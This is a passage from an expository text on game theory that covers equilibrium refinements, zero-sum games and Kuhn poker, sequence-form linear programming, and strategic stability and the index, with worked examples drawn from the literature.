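| **Player 1 votes for player 2** | 10 − 9*e* | 10 |

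Player 1 does better to vote for player 2 in both cases, because he would rather player 2 made the mistake. More generally, at least one player is as likely to err as the other, and that player must vote for the other with certainty. But voting for oneself and then deciding correctly weakly dominates voting for the other. If player 1 ignores his own mistakes, the top row becomes 10 − 4.5*e* and 10, and the bottom row stays the same, so he votes for himself. Both players vote for themselves in the only equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies.

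Mertens concluded that the "quasi" concept was "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself". Blume and Meier, who quote him in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (2019), are less satisfied with it. Quasi-perfection lets the player in the one-player game go on to the second choice, which they find odd if mistakes are possible at all. In their refinement, players allow for their own future mistakes but treat them as infinitely less likely than other players' mistakes. The player then takes the sure payoff in the one-player game and keeps the move in van Damme's example.

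These disputes need not affect payoffs. Both players get 10 in every Nash equilibrium of the voting game, because whoever gets to decide will decide correctly.

### When costly mistakes are rarer

Van Damme also used a game in which the relative likelihood of two mistakes does affect payoffs. Player 1 chooses T or B, and after B he chooses U or D. D ends the game. After T or U, player 2 chooses L or R without knowing which of the two player 1 played.

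| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B, then U** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B, then D** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In one component, the players choose T and L and earn 4 and 1. In the other, player 1 plays B and D, and each player earns 2. Player 1 has no reason to deviate if player 2 plans R with probability at least 2/3, since T then gives him at most 2. R is her best response if she thinks an unexpected move is more likely to be U than T. Both perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium allow this, because they let mistakes at player 1's second choice be far more likely than mistakes at his first.

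It would be strange for player 2 to expect U by mistake, however, because U gives player 1 nothing whatever she does, while T gives him at least 1. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, requires that players make worse mistakes much less often. For a small number ε, if one strategy is strictly worse than another against the others' strategies, the player uses the worse one at most ε times as often as the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such strategies as ε goes to zero. Here player 2 must think that T is far more likely than U, so she plays L, and player 1 switches to T. This eliminates the component that pays 2 to each player, and player 2's payoff falls by half.

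Rearranging the tree has the same effect. Suppose player 1 first decides whether to take the payoffs of 2 and 2, and chooses between T and U only if he declines. The payoff table does not change, but the part of the game after he declines is now a proper subgame. In that subgame, T is better than U for him whatever player 2 does, so she answers with L. Subgame perfection alone therefore removes the second component.

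Selten thought that game trees contain information that payoff tables omit, so he accepted that which equilibria pass the test could depend on the tree. Hillas and Kohlberg disagree, because a player who chooses a complete plan in advance can consider everything that would matter during play. Properness uses only the table, and van Damme proved that a proper equilibrium is quasi-perfect in every tree with the same table.

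Every perfect or quasi-perfect equilibrium is sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect, but the converses are false. In some games, such as Mertens's voting game, no equilibrium is both perfect and quasi-perfect, so a refinement that requires both properties cannot select an equilibrium in every game.

For most payoffs, perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria use the same strategies. Kreps and Wilson, followed by Lawrence Blume and William Zame, showed this for perfect and sequential equilibria when payoffs are generic. Pimienta and Shen (2010) extended the result to quasi-perfect equilibria in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*. Properness can still rule out more equilibria for generic payoffs. If the numbers in van Damme's table change slightly, both components remain, and properness still removes the one in which player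 1 plays D.

### Trimming a component without choosing one

In the three-component game, these refinements shrink one component and remove none. In the L component, player 1 never plays R, so player 2 can plan *c* with any probability γ from 1/12 to 1. But if player 1 plays R by mistake, the cycle of preferences at the *c*/*d* set leaves only one stable pair of plans, which shrinks the component from a segment to a point. In that pair, player 1 plays S with probability 1/3 and γ is 2/3.

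Without consistency, player 1 could plan T while player 2 believed that he would have played S, and she could justify *c* with γ = 1. Consistent beliefs at the *c*/*d* information set must reflect what player 1 plans to do after R, however rare R is. Removing weakly dominated strategies doesn't shorten the segment, since *c* is better against S and *d* is better against T. Von Stengel and colleagues therefore warn that the equilibria their algorithm finds, such as the one with γ = 1, are perfect for the payoff table but not necessarily for the tree.

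Properness selects the same point from the table alone. At γ = 2/3, S and T each give player 1 7 less than L, so he can make both mistakes at comparable rates. At any other γ, one mistake lowers his payoff less than the other, so he makes it far more often, and player 2 would adjust her plan to it.

The ST and LST components have no unreached information sets, so every equilibrium in them is sequential. The ST equilibrium survives mistakes as long as player 2 plays *a* with probability less than 1/8 and player 1 plays L with probability less than 5/14. The LST equilibrium is unstable, but it passes every test automatically because the players use every move in it. All three outcomes survive, and player 1 may still earn 11 or 4.

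The beer–quiche game gives the same result, even under the strictest test. In the quiche component, suppose the receiver would duel with anyone who had beer. A weak sender who had beer by mistake would lose 3, and a strong one would lose 1. But the sender plans before he learns his type, and he is weak only one time in ten, so the weak type's mistake lowers his expected payoff by 0.3 and the strong type's by 0.9. Under properness, the receiver should therefore assume that anyone who has beer is weak, and duel. Both the quiche and beer components survive, so the sender's expected payoff may still be 2.1 or 2.9.

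For generic payoffs, each player earns the same in every equilibrium of a component, so a refinement can change the possible payoffs only by eliminating a whole component. It does so if every plan that sustains the component would be bad to carry out. This is the case in von Stengel's example and in Selten's horse. The L and quiche components remain because each has at least one sustaining plan that would not be bad to carry out.

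These refinements also don't favour equilibria with high payoffs. Hillas and Kohlberg describe a game in which two players get 10 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. The equilibrium with payoffs of 1 passes every test, because neither player wants to switch unless the other does so by mistake more than one time in 11. Hillas and Kohlberg concede that this equilibrium is unintuitive, but consider it perfectly self-enforcing.

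### Deviations that are not mistakes

All these definitions assume that everyone keeps playing rationally after an unexpected move. Kaushik Basu, Elchanan Ben-Porath and Reny have criticized this assumption because the unexpected move may be evidence that its player is not rational. Hillas and Kohlberg reply that the problem is harmless if the move was obviously foolish. For example, if player 1 can take 3 at once and could never get more than 2 by continuing, it doesn't matter what player 2 would think if player 1 continued. They admit that this reply is weaker when a move looks foolish only after one works out what would follow it. In von Stengel's example, L could give player 1 as much as 6, so whether it is a mistake depends on the plan that is in dispute.

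Rejected payoffs can become possible again if players doubt what the others want. Drew Fudenberg, Kreps and David Levine, and separately Reny, let players conclude that someone who makes an unexpected move has different payoffs from those in the game's description. Any equilibrium that is perfect for the payoff table then becomes self-enforcing. In von Stengel's example, player 2 can reason that a player 1 who chooses L must be unusually fond of S, so *l* is a sensible reply, which restores the payoffs of 3 and 4. The rejected component of Selten's horse is restored only if player 1's unexpected choice of B also makes player 2 doubt that *player 3* will play D. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine showed that if an unexpected move can raise doubts about everyone's payoffs, every Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing.

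Results also depend on whether players make mistakes in choosing moves or in observing them. In Bagwell's game, the subgame perfect equilibrium survives occasional slips by player 1 but not occasional misreadings by player 2. When player 1 slips, player 2 sees the actual move and responds correctly.

Finally, a player may deviate on purpose. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), another group of refinements, including strategic stability, comes from the idea that unexpected moves may be "deliberate attempts to influence opponents' play". Under Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion, which rules out the quiche component, an unexpected breakfast counts as such an attempt. In the ST component of the three-component game, player 1 cannot influence player 2 by deviating, because player 2 cannot tell that he has done so.

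## Two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria pay the same

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses, and each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium. A player who has found one equilibrium therefore doesn't need to know which one the opponent is playing. The equilibria still differ in how much a player wins from an opponent who makes mistakes.

### One value and one component

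Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be player 1's expected payoff when he uses strategy *x* and player 2 uses *y*. She gets −*u*(*x*, *y*), so she wants *u* to be as small as possible. Suppose (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′) are both equilibria. Player 1 cannot gain by switching from *x* to *x*′ when she plays *y*, and she cannot gain by switching from *y*′ to *y* when he plays *x*′. Therefore

*u*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x*′, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x*′, *y*′).

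Swapping the two equilibria gives *u*(*x*′, *y*′) ≥ *u*(*x*, *y*′) ≥ *u*(*x*, *y*), so all four payoffs are equal. This common payoff is the value of the game, *v*.

The players can also combine strategies from different equilibria. Against *y*, player 1 can get at most *v*, and *x*′ gives him *v*, so *x*′ is a best response to *y*. Against *x*′, player 2 cannot push player 1's payoff below *v*, and *y* holds it at *v*, so *y* is a best response to *x*′. The pair (*x*′, *y*) is therefore an equilibrium too. This property, called interchangeability, makes every two-player zero-sum game "solvable" in Nash's sense.

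Now suppose player 1 tosses a coin, fair or biased, to choose between *x* and *x*′. Each gives him at least *v* against anything player 2 does and exactly *v* against *y*, so the mixture does too, and it is also an equilibrium strategy. The same is true of player 2's strategies. This makes the set of equilibria convex, so it is a single component, whether or not the payoffs are generic. Player 1 has to toss the coin before play starts, because averaging two behaviour strategies move by move can produce a different strategy, as Schmid (2021) warns in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*.

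The equilibrium strategy *x* also guarantees player 1 at least *v* whatever player 2 does, and he cannot guarantee more, because *y* holds him to *v*. Conversely, any two strategies that give each player the best possible guarantee form an equilibrium. This follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which states that the most player 1 can guarantee himself equals the least to which player 2 can hold him. Schmid concludes that in games like poker, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often cannot lose on average.

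### A family of equilibria in Kuhn poker

In two-player Kuhn poker, each player puts a dollar in the pot before the deal. If player 1 bets, player 2 calls or folds. If player 1 checks, player 2 checks or bets, and player 1 calls or folds in response to a bet. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists the equilibrium strategies, which depend on one number *b* between 0 and 1/3. The table gives the probability of each move.

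| Card | Player 1 bets first | Player 1 calls after checking | Player 2 bets after a check | Player 2 calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jack** | *b* | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Queen** | 0 | 1/3 + *b* | 0 | 1/3 |
| **King** | 3*b* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

According to *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021), the game has no other equilibria. Player 1 can choose how often to bluff with the Jack, but this choice fixes his other probabilities. For example, he must bet with the King three times as often as with the Jack. When player 2 holds the Queen, calling instead of folding gains her 3 if he is bluffing and loses her 1 if he has the King, so only this ratio makes her indifferent between the two.

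His payoff in each deal depends on *b*, but the differences cancel:

- With the Jack, he gets −1 + *b* against the Queen and −1 − *b* against the King.
- With the Queen, he gets 2/3 + *b* against the Jack and −4/3 − *b* against the King.
- With the King, he gets 4/3 − *b* against the Jack and 1 + *b* against the Queen.

The six payoffs add up to −1/3, so he loses an average of 1/18 of a dollar per hand, whatever *b* is. He bets more often as *b* rises, so the outcome changes along this component while the average payoffs stay the same.

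Player 2 has no such freedom, even at information sets that play never reaches. If *b* = 0, player 1 never bets first, but player 2 must still plan to call with the Queen exactly one time in three. Player 1 would gain by bluffing with the Jack if she called less often, and by betting with the King if she called more often.

### Sequences instead of complete plans

You can find an equilibrium of a zero-sum payoff table by solving a linear programme, which means maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. Player 1 chooses probabilities for his rows to maximise a number *t*, and every column must give him an average payoff of at least *t*. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) explains that the equilibria are exactly the pairs of solutions to this programme and a matching one for player 2.

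Computers solve linear programmes quickly, but the payoff table may be far larger than the game tree. Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, count the pure strategies in Kuhn poker with a deck of *n* cards. Player 1 has 3ⁿ, if plans that differ only at points ruled out by his own earlier moves are counted as one, and player 2 has 4ⁿ. With eight cards, the table has 6,561 rows and 65,536 columns, while the tree has only 505 points.

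The probabilities of single moves would be more compact unknowns, but payoffs are not linear in them. For example, the probability that player 1 checks and then calls is a product of two unknowns.

Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel avoided both problems in 1994 with the sequence form. Its unknowns are the weights of sequences of a player's own moves, where the weight of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its moves. With the Queen, player 1 has four sequences, whose weights *w* must satisfy two equations:

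- *w*(bet) + *w*(check) = 1
- *w*(check, call) + *w*(check, fold) = *w*(check)

In equilibrium, these weights are 0 for betting, 1 for checking, 1/3 + *b* for checking and calling, and 2/3 − *b* for checking and folding. The probability of reaching an end point is the weight of player 1's sequence times the weight of player 2's sequence times the probability of the deal. The payoff is therefore linear in each player's weights when the other's are fixed. With *n* cards, each player has 4*n* + 1 sequences, including the empty one, so there are 13 with three cards and 33 with eight. The method needs perfect recall, which ensures that only one sequence of a player's own moves leads to each of that player's information sets.

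The linear programme for player 1 also has an unknown for each of player 2's information sets, which measures how much he can count on from play that passes through it. Suppose she holds the Queen and faces a bet. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that he bets with the Jack and with the King. If she folds, he wins 1 with either card. If she calls, he loses 2 with the Jack and wins 2 with the King. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the unknown *z* for this information set must satisfy

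- *z* ≤ (*p* + *q*)/6, in case she folds
- *z* ≤ (2*q* − 2*p*)/6, in case she calls.

The programme maximises the sum of these unknowns over her six information sets. The two limits on *z* are equal when *q* = 3*p*, which holds in every equilibrium. With three cards, the whole programme has 19 unknowns, 7 equations and 12 inequalities. In games where player 2 moves more than once, the unknown for a later information set appears in the inequality for the earlier move that leads to it.

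Koller and Pfeffer built the method into a system called Gala. It solved the linear programme for each of their poker games in less than ten seconds, including games for which they could not use the payoff table. Miltersen and Sørensen report in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* that other researchers later applied the method to simplified versions of Texas Hold'em with about ten million positions each.

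### Equilibria that waste an opponent's mistakes

The linear programme maximises what player 1 can guarantee, and in Kuhn poker every *b* gives the same guarantee. But *b* matters if player 2 makes mistakes. Suppose she calls every bet, even with the Jack. Player 1 then wins 2 instead of 1 when he bets with the King against her Jack, which happens more often if *b* is large. Her extra calls with the Queen don't change his average payoff. Now suppose her only mistake is to bet with the Queen after every check. Player 1 then wins 2 instead of 1 when he checks with the King against her Queen, which happens more often if *b* is small. His expected payoffs are as follows.

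| Player 2's behaviour | General formula | *b* = 0 | *b* = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mistakes** | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| **Calls every bet** | −1/18 + *b*/2 | −1/18 | 1/9 |
| **Always bets with the Queen after a check** | 1/9 − *b*/2 | 1/9 | −1/18 |

Equilibrium strategies can miss much larger gains from an opponent's mistake. Koller and Pfeffer (1997), in *Representations and Solutions for Game-Theoretic Problems*, imagine a player who can guarantee himself $1. His opponent then makes a mistake that would let him win $10,000 at once. An equilibrium strategy may ignore this chance and continue towards the original $1, because it only has to guarantee that amount.

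In Miltersen and Sørensen's example, guess-the-ace, a dealer shuffles a standard deck of 52 cards. Player 1 can end the game with no payment, or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly answering whether the top card is the ace of spades. In equilibrium he never makes the offer, so any strategy of player 2's is a best response. Miltersen and Sørensen solved the game with the Koller–Megiddo–von Stengel method, using the software package Gambit, and found an equilibrium in which player 2 would always answer "yes". If player 1 did make the offer, this would earn her about $19 on average, while "no" would earn her about $981. Subgame perfection does not rule out this equilibrium, because the tree has no proper subgame.

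An equilibrium strategy can also fail to exploit mistakes that the opponent has yet to make. Miltersen and Sørensen add the option of a one-dollar raise to Kuhn poker, with an ace as the highest card. In the equilibrium they computed, player 1 checks with the ace, and player 2 sometimes bluffs with the lowest card. Player 1 then only calls, although he knows that he has the best hand. Raising would gain him nothing against an opponent who never calls the raise, but it could not lose him anything, and he would win more if player 2 called by mistake.

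### Adding mistakes to the linear programme

Miltersen and Sørensen fix this by giving every sequence of moves a positive weight. They choose a small number ε, require each sequence of *k* moves to have a weight of at least εᵏ, solve the linear programme, and let ε go to zero. They prove that the limit is a quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for their opponent's future mistakes but not their own.

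In guess-the-ace, player 1 must then make the offer with probability at least ε, so player 2 sometimes has to answer it. Answering "no" earns her 51 times as much on average as answering "yes". She therefore answers "yes" only with the minimum probability ε, which goes to zero in the limit.

The minimum depends on the length of the sequence so that players ignore their own future mistakes. In the earlier one-player game, the player takes 0 at once or goes on to choose between 0 and −1. A minimum probability for each *move* would make going on risky, so she would avoid it. With a minimum weight of ε² for the *sequence* that ends in −1, going on more often does not increase her risk of getting −1.

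A computer can treat ε as a symbol instead of solving the programme again for smaller and smaller values. But one has to take the limits of the move probabilities, not of the weights. Suppose the sequence leading to an information set has weight 4ε, and adding one move gives a sequence with weight 3ε. Both weights go to zero as ε does, but the probability of that move stays at 3/4.

The computation time is polynomial, growing no faster than a fixed power of the size of the tree. The resulting strategies still guarantee the value. They are also sequential and never weakly dominated, so player 2 answers "no" in guess-the-ace and player 1 raises with the ace.

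They are not necessarily the best strategies against a particular opponent. In Kuhn poker, player 2 can make four kinds of mistake: calling a bet with the Jack, folding the King to a bet, betting with the Queen after a check, and checking with the King after a check. If she makes each of them with probability ε, player 1's expected payoff rises by ε(4/3 + 4*b*)/6, which is largest when *b* = 1/3, so the algorithm selects this equilibrium. *AlphaExploitem* also uses it as its standard opponent. Yet it is the worst equilibrium in the family against someone who always bets with the Queen after a check.

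### Which mistakes to expect

Quasi-perfection can even leave a player open to exploitation after receiving a gift. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) shows this with the game "Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning". Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses correctly. Bob may also give her a penny as a gift before she guesses. The value of the game is half a penny, so in equilibrium Bob never gives the gift.

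If he does, Alice can guarantee herself 1.5 pennies by guessing heads or tails with equal probability. But in one quasi-perfect equilibrium she always guesses heads after a gift, so she gets only 1 if he has hidden the penny tails up. The algorithm can return this equilibrium because "heads, gift" and "tails, gift" are both sequences of two moves, with the same minimum weight of ε². She then learns nothing about the penny from the gift, so she is indifferent between her guesses.

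Proper equilibrium solves the problem by assuming that players make worse mistakes much less often. If Alice leaned towards heads after a gift, Bob would lose less by giving it when the penny was tails up. He would then make that mistake far more often, so she should guess tails instead. The same argument rules out leaning towards tails, so she must guess heads and tails with equal probability.

Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, adapt a procedure by Melvin Dresher that finds such strategies. In their example, Bob has a third option, teasing Alice by hiding nothing. He always does so in equilibrium, the value is 0, and every strategy of Alice's is optimal. The procedure first solves the game and identifies Bob's mistakes, which here are the two ways of hiding a real penny. It then selects, from Alice's optimal strategies, the one that gains her the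 most in the worst case if he makes one of these mistakes. Here she should guess heads half the time, which gains her half a penny. In larger games, the procedure repeats these steps until no mistakes remain to exploit.

Miltersen and Sørensen extend the procedure to game trees, where it still takes polynomial time. It can prescribe surprising strategies, such as opening noughts and crosses in the middle square with probability 1/13. Miltersen and Sørensen justify such mixing by imagining an opponent who decides before the game which mistakes to train to avoid, and who could prepare for a predictable opening.

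Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, argues that players should allow only for mistakes they have seen. In his example, player 1 gets a winning or a losing hand with equal probability, each player puts 50 cents in the pot, and player 1 bets 0, 1 or 2 dollars. Player 2 then calls or folds without seeing player 1's hand. In equilibrium, player 1 never bets 1 dollar, and player 2 can plan to call that bet with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3. Perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium both allow the whole range.

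If player 1 does bet 1, he loses 2/3 − *c* relative to his best move with a winning hand, and 2*c* − 1 with a losing one. Ganzfried assumes that player 1 has to bet 1 occasionally but otherwise plays as well as he can. If one loss were smaller, player 1 would bet 1 only with that hand, and player 2 could work out which hand he had. The two losses must therefore be equal, so *c* = 5/9, and player 2 gains 1/9 whichever hand he holds.

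Ganzfried shows that properness also allows the whole range if it compares only moves within one information set. But the version that settles the Christmas game compares mistakes across both hands, and it also gives 5/9. Ganzfried's definition has the advantage that a program can apply it during play, after each move it observes. He adds that a player with real data about an opponent should use that instead.

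### With a third player or a sum that is not zero

The proof that all equilibria have the same value relies on the fact that a change of strategy that does not help player 2 cannot hurt player 1. This is no longer true if the payoffs do not sum to zero. In Nash's example, the two pure equilibria pay player 1 different amounts, and both players lose if each plays a strategy from a different equilibrium.

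With three players, the result fails even if the payoffs sum to zero. Schmid points out that any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a dummy player who never moves and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. In Nash's example, the dummy would get −3 in each pure equilibrium and 1/2 in the mixed one.

Equilibrium strategies also no longer guarantee the equilibrium payoff. In the mixed equilibrium of Nash's example, player 1 expects −1/4, which is no more than he could guarantee himself with a different strategy. His equilibrium strategy does not guarantee −1/4, because he gets −11/4 if player 2 responds with α.

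*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) describes a program that plays three-player Kuhn poker. The program uses the equilibrium strategy with the highest worst-case payoff, assuming both opponents also play strategies from the known family of equilibria. That payoff is not guaranteed against opponents who play anything else.

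## Forward induction, strategic stability and the index

Outside zero-sum games, refinements based on small mistakes often leave several equilibrium components with different payoffs. Other tests can remove a whole component. In a forward-induction argument, players treat an unexpected move as deliberate and work out what the player who made it hoped to gain. Strategic stability requires a set of equilibria to survive every small disturbance of a certain kind. The index, which is often easy to calculate, shows which components survive such disturbances.

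### What an unexpected move reveals

The entry game is the earlier example from Pahl and Pimienta in which player 1 can stay out.

| | Player 2: *l* | Player 2: *r* |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Enter, then L** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Enter, then R** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In the "out" component, player 1 stays out because player 2 plans to play *r* with probability at least 1/3. Staying out is subgame perfect if play after entry would be either R and *r* or a mixed equilibrium in which player 2 plays *r* with probability 3/4 and player 1's expected payoff is 3/4.

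Suppose player 2 expected player 1 to stay out but sees that he has entered. He has given up a certain payoff of 2, and R could give him at most 1, so entering makes sense only if he means to play L and hopes for 3. She should therefore play *l*. If he foresees this, he enters, which eliminates the "out" component. Player 2's payoff falls from 2 to 1 because she can infer what he means to play.

Repeated elimination of dominated strategies gives the same answer. Staying out is better for player 1 than entering and playing R, whatever player 2 does. Once R is eliminated, *l* is never worse for player 2 than *r* and is better if player 1 enters. Once *r* is eliminated, player 1 prefers entering and playing L to staying out.

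Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion applies this reasoning to signalling games. For each unused signal, the receiver rules out any type who could only do worse than his equilibrium payoff by sending it. The equilibrium fails if some remaining type would then gain from the signal, whichever best response the receiver chose. In the quiche component of the beer–quiche game, only a strong sender could gain from having beer. The receiver should therefore conclude that anyone who has beer is strong, and not duel him. Strong senders then switch to beer, so the equilibrium fails. When everyone has beer, only a weak sender could gain from quiche, so the receiver is right to duel after quiche and the equilibrium passes the criterion.

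If strong senders switched to beer, quiche would reveal weakness, so weak senders would want beer too, and beer would no longer prove that a sender is strong. This objection does not save the quiche component in this game, because nine in ten senders are strong and the receiver would still not duel after beer. It would have more force if a larger share of senders were weak.

### Equivalent descriptions of the same game

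A sceptic can reply that player 1 may have entered by mistake, in which case his entry is no evidence about his next move. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, approached the problem by listing conditions that any good solution should meet. It should agree with backward induction, survive the elimination of dominated strategies, and be invariant, meaning that it is the same for all equivalent descriptions of a game. Two descriptions are equivalent if they differ only in strategies that duplicate other strategies or mixtures of them.

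Invariance is a stronger requirement than it seems. Suppose we add a lottery to player 1's options in the entry game that keeps him out with probability 3/4 and makes him enter and play L with probability 1/4. He could already randomise this way, so the lottery gives him nothing new. The payoffs are 2.25 for player 1 and 1.75 for player 2 if she plays *l*, and 1.5 for each if she plays *r*.

The tree can also be drawn so that player 1 first decides whether to stay out for certain. If he does not, he chooses between the lottery, L and R, and player 2 chooses *l* or *r* without seeing his choice. This part of the tree is a proper subgame. R gives player 1 at most 1 and the lottery gives him at least 1.5, so he never plays R. Player 2 then does better with *l*, whether player 1 has chosen L or the lottery. Against *l*, player 1 prefers L, which gives him 3. The subgame's only equilibrium is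 therefore (L, *l*), so subgame perfection alone now removes the "out" component, without anyone having to interpret a surprising move.

In *On Forward Induction*, Wilson and Govindan (2007) proved a general version for two players. Suppose a set of equilibria includes a proper equilibrium of every game that has the same payoff table once duplicate strategies are removed. Then the set must also contain a proper equilibrium of the game left after deleting the strategies that are inferior replies to every equilibrium in the set. Invariance and a strong form of backward induction therefore imply a form of forward induction.

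### Surviving every small mistake

A perfect or proper equilibrium has to be robust to only one suitable pattern of mistakes, while Kohlberg and Mertens's stable sets have to be robust to every pattern. The game must still have an equilibrium close to the set after we impose any small minimum probabilities on the players' strategies, and no smaller closed set may have this property.

The quiche component is not strategically stable. Suppose weak and strong senders choose beer by mistake equally often. Nine in ten of the accidental beer drinkers are then strong, so the receiver does not duel with them, and strong senders start to choose beer on purpose. The receiver would duel with beer drinkers again only if weak senders also chose beer on purpose, which they never want to do. Properness did not remove this component because it allows weak senders to make the mistake far more often than strong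 senders.

The beer component survives the corresponding test. If both types have quiche by mistake equally often, some weak senders can also choose it deliberately, until half of the senders who have quiche are weak. The receiver is then willing to duel half the time, which makes a weak sender indifferent between the two breakfasts. The resulting equilibrium is close to the component.

A single equilibrium may not be robust to every pattern of mistakes. *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability* (Hauk and Hurkens, 1999) reproduces an example from van Damme (1989). Player 1 can stay out, which pays each player 2, or enter the following game.

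| | Player 2: *l* | Player 2: *c* | Player 2: *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

Suppose player 1 enters by mistake. Player 2 is indifferent between *l* and *c* if two thirds of his mistakes are T. If more of them are T, she would play *l* for certain and he would want to enter. But if she plans *l* with probability 1/3 and *c* with probability 2/3, B gives him a payoff of exactly 2, so he is willing to add enough B to bring the share of T back to two thirds. If too few of his mistakes are T, she has to plan *l* with probability 2/3 and *c* with probability 1/3, which makes him willing to add T instead. Neither plan works in both cases, but together they form a stable set.

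This is an awkward result for stability, because both players would be better off with T and *l*, which pay each of them 3. Forward induction also favours T with *l*, because it is the only equilibrium after entry that pays player 1 more than 2. The other two pay him 3/2. Eliminating dominated strategies cannot single out T with *l*, since B might also pay him 3.

If the disturbances are small changes in payoffs, a solution may have to be even larger. Kohlberg and Mertens constructed a game with three strategies per player whose only component of equilibria is a ring of line segments. Savani and von Stengel describe an equivalent game and explain that, for any point on the ring, some small change in payoffs leaves an equilibrium only near that point. A solution that is robust to all such changes must therefore include the whole ring.

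Kohlberg and Mertens's definition also allows some stable sets that contain no sequential equilibrium, a technical flaw that Mertens repaired with a more demanding definition. For generic payoffs, the choice between later definitions matters less because several of them select the same outcomes, as Govindan and Wilson (2007) proved in *Stable Outcomes of Generic Games in Extensive Form*. They also derived a computational test that usually identifies these outcomes.

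### Counting crossings

The index comes from the theory of fixed points, which Nash used to prove that equilibria exist. A continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point wherever its graph meets the diagonal. If we extend the graph horizontally beyond both ends, it starts above the diagonal and finishes below it.

Each crossing of the diagonal from above to below counts +1, and each crossing from below to above counts −1. Downward crossings must outnumber upward ones by exactly one, so the total is +1. A point where the graph touches the diagonal and turns back counts 0, because a small shift of the graph either removes the contact or turns it into two crossings, one +1 and one −1. A stretch along the diagonal counts +1, −1 or 0, depending on which side the graph comes from and which side it leaves on.

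Nash's two-by-two example follows this pattern. Let *q* be the probability player 1 assigns to player 2 playing α. When *q* is below 3/8, he plays *b* and her best response is β, so the function returns 0. When *q* is above 3/8, he plays *a* and her best response is α, so the function returns 1. If we replace the jump at 3/8 with a steep climb, the graph crosses the diagonal downwards at 0, upwards at 3/8 and downwards at 1, so the two pure equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has index −1.

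Larger games need functions of many variables, and the index of an isolated equilibrium is then usually the sign of a determinant. For a component, one changes the payoffs slightly in a generic way and adds up the indices of the equilibria that appear nearby. The total is the same for every such change. In many games, though, two rules are enough:

- A strict equilibrium has index +1.
- The indices of all components add up to +1.

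In the entry game, L with *l* is strict, so its index is +1 and the "out" component has index 0. We can check this by changing the payoffs slightly. Suppose player 2 gets a tiny bonus if she has planned *l* and player 1 stays out. She would then play *r* only if player 1 might play R, which he never wants to do. So she plays *l*, he enters, and no equilibrium remains near the component.

If she gets the bonus for *r* instead, two equilibria appear. In one, he stays out and she plays *r*. This equilibrium is strict and has index +1. In the other, she plays *r* with probability 1/3, and he enters with L just often enough to offset her bonus. Its index is −1, so the indices again sum to 0.

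Changing the payoffs in the tree could not produce these bonuses, because staying out leads to the same end point whatever she has planned. The index therefore tests a component against a wider range of changes than the tree allows. Mistakes have a similar effect to some of these changes. For example, if player 1 sometimes enters with L by accident, *l* gains a small advantage, as it does from a bonus.

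This wider range explains what happens in van Damme's game. T with *l* is a strict equilibrium, so the component in which player 1 stays out has index 0. Suppose player 2 gets a small bonus for *l* when player 1 stays out. Player 1 would have to enter with B to offset the bonus, but against B player 2 prefers *r* to *c*, and any mixture of *l* and *r* makes T worth 3 to player 1. The bonus therefore removes the component, although no pattern of mistakes could. Hauk and Hurkens report Robert Wilson's view that one should first select components that survive all small payoff changes, and only then consider dominated strategies.

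A component with index 0 can survive some disturbances. In Bagwell's game, the component that gives each player a payoff of 4 has index 0, since occasional slips by player 1 eliminate it. But if there is instead a 1 per cent chance of misreading his move, two equilibria remain near the component, with indices +1 and −1.

### A robust component with index 0

With one variable, a small shift can always remove a component with index 0. In games with more strategies, such a component may survive every small change in the payoffs. Hauk and Hurkens found an example in which player 1 can either stay out, which gives each player 0, or enter this game.

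| | Player 2: *l* | Player 2: *c* | Player 2: *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | 5, 4 | −15, 0 | −11, 2 |
| **Player 1: M** | −23, 0 | −1, 8 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1: B** | −1, 2 | −21, −2 | 1, 3 |

The equilibrium (T, *l*) is strict, and it is the only equilibrium after entry that gives player 1 more than 0, so the "out" component again has index 0. Player 2's plans in this component form a hexagon.

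In van Damme's game, giving her a small bonus for *l* when he stays out was enough to destroy the component. With the same bonus here, she can mix *l* and *r* equally, which gives him exactly 0 from B and less from T and M. She prefers *r* to *l* against B, so he enters with B just often enough to offset the bonus. Hauk and Hurkens show that, for every combination of bonuses, at least one corner of the hexagon supports a nearby equilibrium in this way.

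They also explain how this is compatible with index 0. Each corner works for a range of bonuses. As one goes round the hexagon, these ranges rotate clockwise through more than a full turn and then rotate back anticlockwise, so they cover every direction even though their net rotation is zero.

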